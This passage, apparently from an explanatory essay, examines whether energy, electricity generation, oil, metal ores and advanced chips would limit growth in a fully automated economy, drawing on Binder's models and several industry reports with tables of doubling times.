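| Energy | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Half of the metal | 100 | 141 | 200 | 400 |
| All of the metal | 200 | 283 | 400 | 800 |
| Machines made, using half of the metal | 100 | 141 | 200 | 400 |
| Machines made, using up to all of it | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

If production needs inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest input limits growth. If consumers keep their half of the metal, the economy has enough robots for 6.6 million machines by year 8 but makes only 400. If machine makers can outbid consumers, machine production doubles every two years, as energy does, until year 4. By then it uses all the metal and can grow only as fast as mining output.

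Substitutes and idle capacity also delay the shortage. If engineers halved the metal in each machine, or the mines had been running at half capacity, it would start in year 8 instead of year 4. Stockpiles help less. If consumers kept their share, a stock equal to a year's present use would last about 2.7 years, and then production would drop by more than a third.

The AI industry has already run into a series of shortages. MUFG's *Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank presentation, lists AI chips as the bottleneck in 2023–24, memory chips in 2025–26, and energy and the power grid in 2027–28. An article in Scientific American argues that power infrastructure is a more immediate limit than capital or chips.

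The example takes each supply's growth rate as given, but a metal shortage would slow the other three industries, since robots, chip plants and power stations all contain metal. It would also raise metal prices and attract investment to mines. The relevant rate is therefore how fast the slowest industry could grow if it had first claim on the others' output.

### Starting from today's economy

Binder modelled the shift from today's US economy to the fastest-growing mix of industries. The model has 71 industries because the calculation is too slow with all 398. A planner decides at each moment how much every industry produces and how much new capital it gets. Plants can stand idle, but they can't produce more than their equipment allows. Households consume at least as much as today, trade stays at its present level, and production methods don't change except that robots and computers replace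 workers.

In the fastest plan, machinery and metal production double within months, but utilities, mainly electricity, take years. The table shows how long each doubling of their output takes if new capital starts working immediately.

| Assumption | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operating hours | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Central costs for robots and computing, current hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
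| Central costs, plants run around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

Lags and consumption lengthen these times. In the next table, all plants run around the clock, and each cell gives the times for the first and second doublings of utilities, in that order.

| Limit on saving | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4, then 1.4 years | 4.1, then 1.9 years | 5.6, then 2.2 years |
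| 50% of GDP | 2.6, then 1.9 years | 4.3, then 2.3 years | 5.8, then 2.6 years |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8, then 2.8 years | 5.3, then 3.2 years | 6.7, then over 3.3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. With a half-year lag, the second takes about half as long as the first if people can save half of GDP or more, and 60% as long if they save 30%. Saving more than about 70% brings almost no further gain, because more money cannot make the producers of capital goods expand any faster.

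Lags delay doubling more here than in balanced growth. A half-year lag adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, but only about four months to the doubling time of an economy already growing at 0.8 a year. This is probably because the economy has to build in stages, each with its own delay. It needs more machine factories before it can make equipment for power stations. The model also starts with no projects under construction, so nothing new opens during the first half-year. This is too pessimistic, since a real economy always has unfinished plants.

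The model also assumes, too optimistically, that robots can do every job from the first day and that the planner knows exactly which industries to expand. Real investors might need a year or two to redirect their money, and the first robot crews might build slowly. But companies would probably have started building robot factories and power stations before full automation arrived. Binder leaves out both effects because he thinks they are at least as uncertain as the lags.

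### Why utilities lag behind

Utilities are already a large industry and need a lot of capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a capital-output ratio of 7.6 for today's electricity supply. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output a year, including $1 of machinery and $2 of electricity. If machinery makers need $1 of capital per dollar of output, another $1 of capital doubles their industry. Doubling the electricity supply takes about $15 of new capital, and much of that has to come from the small machinery industry.

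Diverting electricity from other users could help more than the model allows. Industry uses about a quarter of US electricity, and homes, shops and offices use most of the rest. A government at war could ration their electricity and more than double the supply to factories before any new power station was finished. The model excludes this by holding consumption at today's level, which is reasonable in peacetime.

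In one version of the model, the planner can demolish buildings and equipment to reuse their parts. This makes utilities double at most a few months sooner, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of their value. The US economy has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of this capital makes things that people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also saves almost no time, because they are less than 2% of consumption.

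### Electricity without fossil fuels

Power can also limit growth after the transition. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry takes to produce as much of its own product as was used to build its capital. For electricity, that amount includes the power used to make turbines, cables and their materials. The economy's growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by that length of time for any industry it depends on.

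| Industry | Payback time with today's fuels | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

With today's fuels, the longest payback time of any industry would allow growth of 9 a year, but the whole economy grows at only 1.15. The gap arises because every industry needs capital made from many others' products, so no single industry explains it. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, not far above the whole economy's rate of 0.48.

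Those rates exclude offices and other capital that serves only workers. The table below includes that capital and gives growth rates for an economy that runs its plants around the clock and gets all its electricity from one source. Like the payback times, these rates ignore construction lags.

| Energy source | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fuels | 0.79 | 11 months |
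| Today's fuels, with oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind without storage, 2030 costs | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

The weakest assumption is four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is too little. Each hour of storage raises the reciprocal of the growth rate by roughly the same amount. In the table, four hours of batteries raise it from 1.47 to 2.22, so twelve hours, enough for a typical night, would raise it to about 3.7. Growth would then be about 0.27 a year and the doubling time about 2.6 years. Cheaper batteries would shorten the doubling time, and so would running the heaviest users of electricity only by day,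 though their equipment would then stand idle at night.

Nuclear plants need no batteries, but they take years to build. Binder prefers solar power for sustained fast growth because large reactors would add long delays.

The model may also underestimate how much electricity the economy would need. It replaces every three units of energy from fuel with one unit of electricity, which raises demand for electricity by 42%. That ratio suits vehicles, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines, but not furnaces and kilns, where a unit of electricity often replaces little more than a unit of fuel. If the ratio were one to one everywhere, demand would rise by 126%. The true figure must lie between the two, so these growth rates are probably somewhat too high.

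### Oil

Oil is the only major resource that Binder expects to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that people have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could still recover about 1,500 billion. Roughly 500 billion barrels went into building today's capital stock. Quadrupling the economy would require adding three times that stock, which would take another 1,500 billion barrels, all the oil that is left to recover.

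The estimate of 500 billion barrels is a rough one, based on investment's share of GDP and the energy used by the industries that supply investment goods. One reader thought it too high because builders and metalworkers rely more on fuels other than oil. The calculation also covers the whole world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if its economy alone quadrupled, the world economy would not double.

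Gas and coal would last longer. Binder writes at one point that oil and gas together could support at most about twice today's capital stock, but his own figures for gas allow growth of eight to ten times. Coal sets no practical limit, though burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

Companies would switch away from oil long before it ran out, as they have done before. Vernon's *The Marginal Energy Source's Past* describes how oil once powered basic industrial processes and generated some electricity. After supply tightened in the 1970s, the world economy reorganised to use less oil outside transport. Factories also already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel commercially, though on a small scale.

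Before that switch, oil would become more expensive to extract. The table shows how the growth rate of 0.79 a year would change if different kinds of extraction needed more capital per unit of output.

| Extraction industry | Twice the capital | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
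| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

### Metals

Metals have much less effect on growth because mining them takes little of the economy's capital. The next table gives estimates from *The AI Industrial Explosion* of how much more capital miners would need per tonne as the economy grew, assuming no new technology or substitutes.

| Metal | Reserves, in years of present production | Economy twice as large | 5 times | 10 times |
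|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 76 | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Aluminium | 64 | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Lithium | 125 | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Copper | 43 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 35 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Cobalt | 38 | 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Dysprosium (for strong magnets) | Over 230 | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |
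| Iridium | 100 | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

Copper is probably the most important of these. In 1900, miners dug ore that was about 2% copper, but the average is now about 0.5%. At half the grade, a mine has to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would take about as much again. Miners would have to turn to ore with 0.37% copper, or 0.15% for an economy ten times as large. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

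Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, and he considers that too high because manufacturers could use other materials. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium is abundant, though smelting it takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Replacing all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year with half that weight of aluminium would take about 170 terawatt-hours, roughly 0.5% of the world's annual electricity.

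Some rarer materials have no such replacement. Dysprosium occurs together with other rare earths, so miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times the mass they wanted. The best magnets that don't need rare earths are far weaker. Another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Users would cut back long before costs rose that far, but gold is important in electronics.

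The speed at which mines could expand is a bigger problem than the amount of metal in the ground. Doubling the stock of copper would take another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of mining at today's rate, so doubling it in one year would require 35 times today's output. An economy of machines could need less copper because it wouldn't have to wire new houses, but it would still need several times today's output within a few years.

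Critics argue that new deposits open too slowly. Their best case is that Binder's transition model groups nearly all metal mines into one industry and lets them expand after the same delay as everything else, which is a year at most in the results above. If mines took several years to open, as in the dispute over mine-building, they would hold back the first doublings. More metal in the ground wouldn't help much, because if copper production doubled every year, known reserves would last about five years, and all the copper that geologists think exists in minable deposits would last only about seven.

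A reader of Forethought's note argued that raw material prices would rise sharply as soon as robots became cheap. A Forethought researcher replied that the factory method already includes the cost of mining, and that new deposits and substitutes have kept up with demand in the past. That record is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year, because it comes from one growing a few per cent a year.

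### Advanced chips

Every robot needs computer chips, and the most advanced chips depend on very few suppliers. Chipmakers print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*.

ASML sold about 31 EUV machines in 2020, 53 in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. At the average growth rate since 2020, yearly sales would take about eight years to double. Chipmakers have roughly 300 of these machines, so doubling that number in one year would require about six times ASML's present output. Newer machines print more wafers an hour, so chip output can grow faster than the number of machines, but chip factories can't increase output by running longer hours because they already work day and night.

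Chipmaking capacity also grows slowly. According to industry forecasts from mid-2025, capacity for the most advanced chips would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, which implies a doubling time of 5.6 years. A new plant costs $20 billion or more and takes about two years to build in Taiwan, and longer in the United States. These rates partly reflect caution about demand, so they don't show how fast chipmakers could expand if they were certain of selling everything they made.

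Yield, the share of chips that work, is a further difficulty. Thousands of production steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand, so they must run real wafers through the factory to find what causes defects. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* concludes that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed would not greatly accelerate advanced chip production over a decade. That scenario has no robots, so it applies more to the years before full automation than to the economy Binder describes.

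A shortage of skilled workers may be the main bottleneck in AI chip manufacturing. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that this shortage will limit growth over the next decade, and that a large expansion is still plausible despite it. Full automation would remove that limit, but it would still be hard to make more lithography machines, whose mirrors and lasers come from a few specialised companies.

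Binder replies that chips are a small share of physical capital. This is a good argument about cost, but chips could still be a bottleneck. The table shows how far output could grow if chips were 1% of costs and chip production never grew. It uses the weak-links formula, which also appears in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase in output |
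|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 7.2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.7 times |
| 0 (fixed recipe) | None |

Chips make up a small share of world industry today because they are plentiful compared with what the economy needs. In a shortage, their price and share would both rise. Precision reducers are also a tiny part of world industry, yet their supply would limit humanoid robot production to 500,000 a year.

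How soon chips would run short depends mostly on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. On Binder's central estimate, a server with eight chips can replace 130 people, so about 10 million chips could do the work of everyone employed in the United States. Chipmakers already produce millions of comparable chips a year, so the first doubling looks manageable. If the machine workforce then doubled every year, it would need another 10 million chips in the first year and 80 million in the fourth, and chip production would have to grow far faster than it does now. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range Binder uses, replacing the same workforce would take a billion chips, and chip supply would limit growth from the start.

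Older lithography machines could get around the EUV shortage, because more companies make them and they can still produce usable AI chips, though at a higher cost. Binder's economy would still double in 18 months if robots and computing cost ten times his central estimate. But older chips also use more electricity for each calculation. By his figures, a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt and its share of a server draws another 0.4. If the chips needed ten times as much power, the total would rise from 1.4 to 5 kilowatts per robot. Most of the extra demand would fall on the electricity industry, which is already the slowest to grow in his model.
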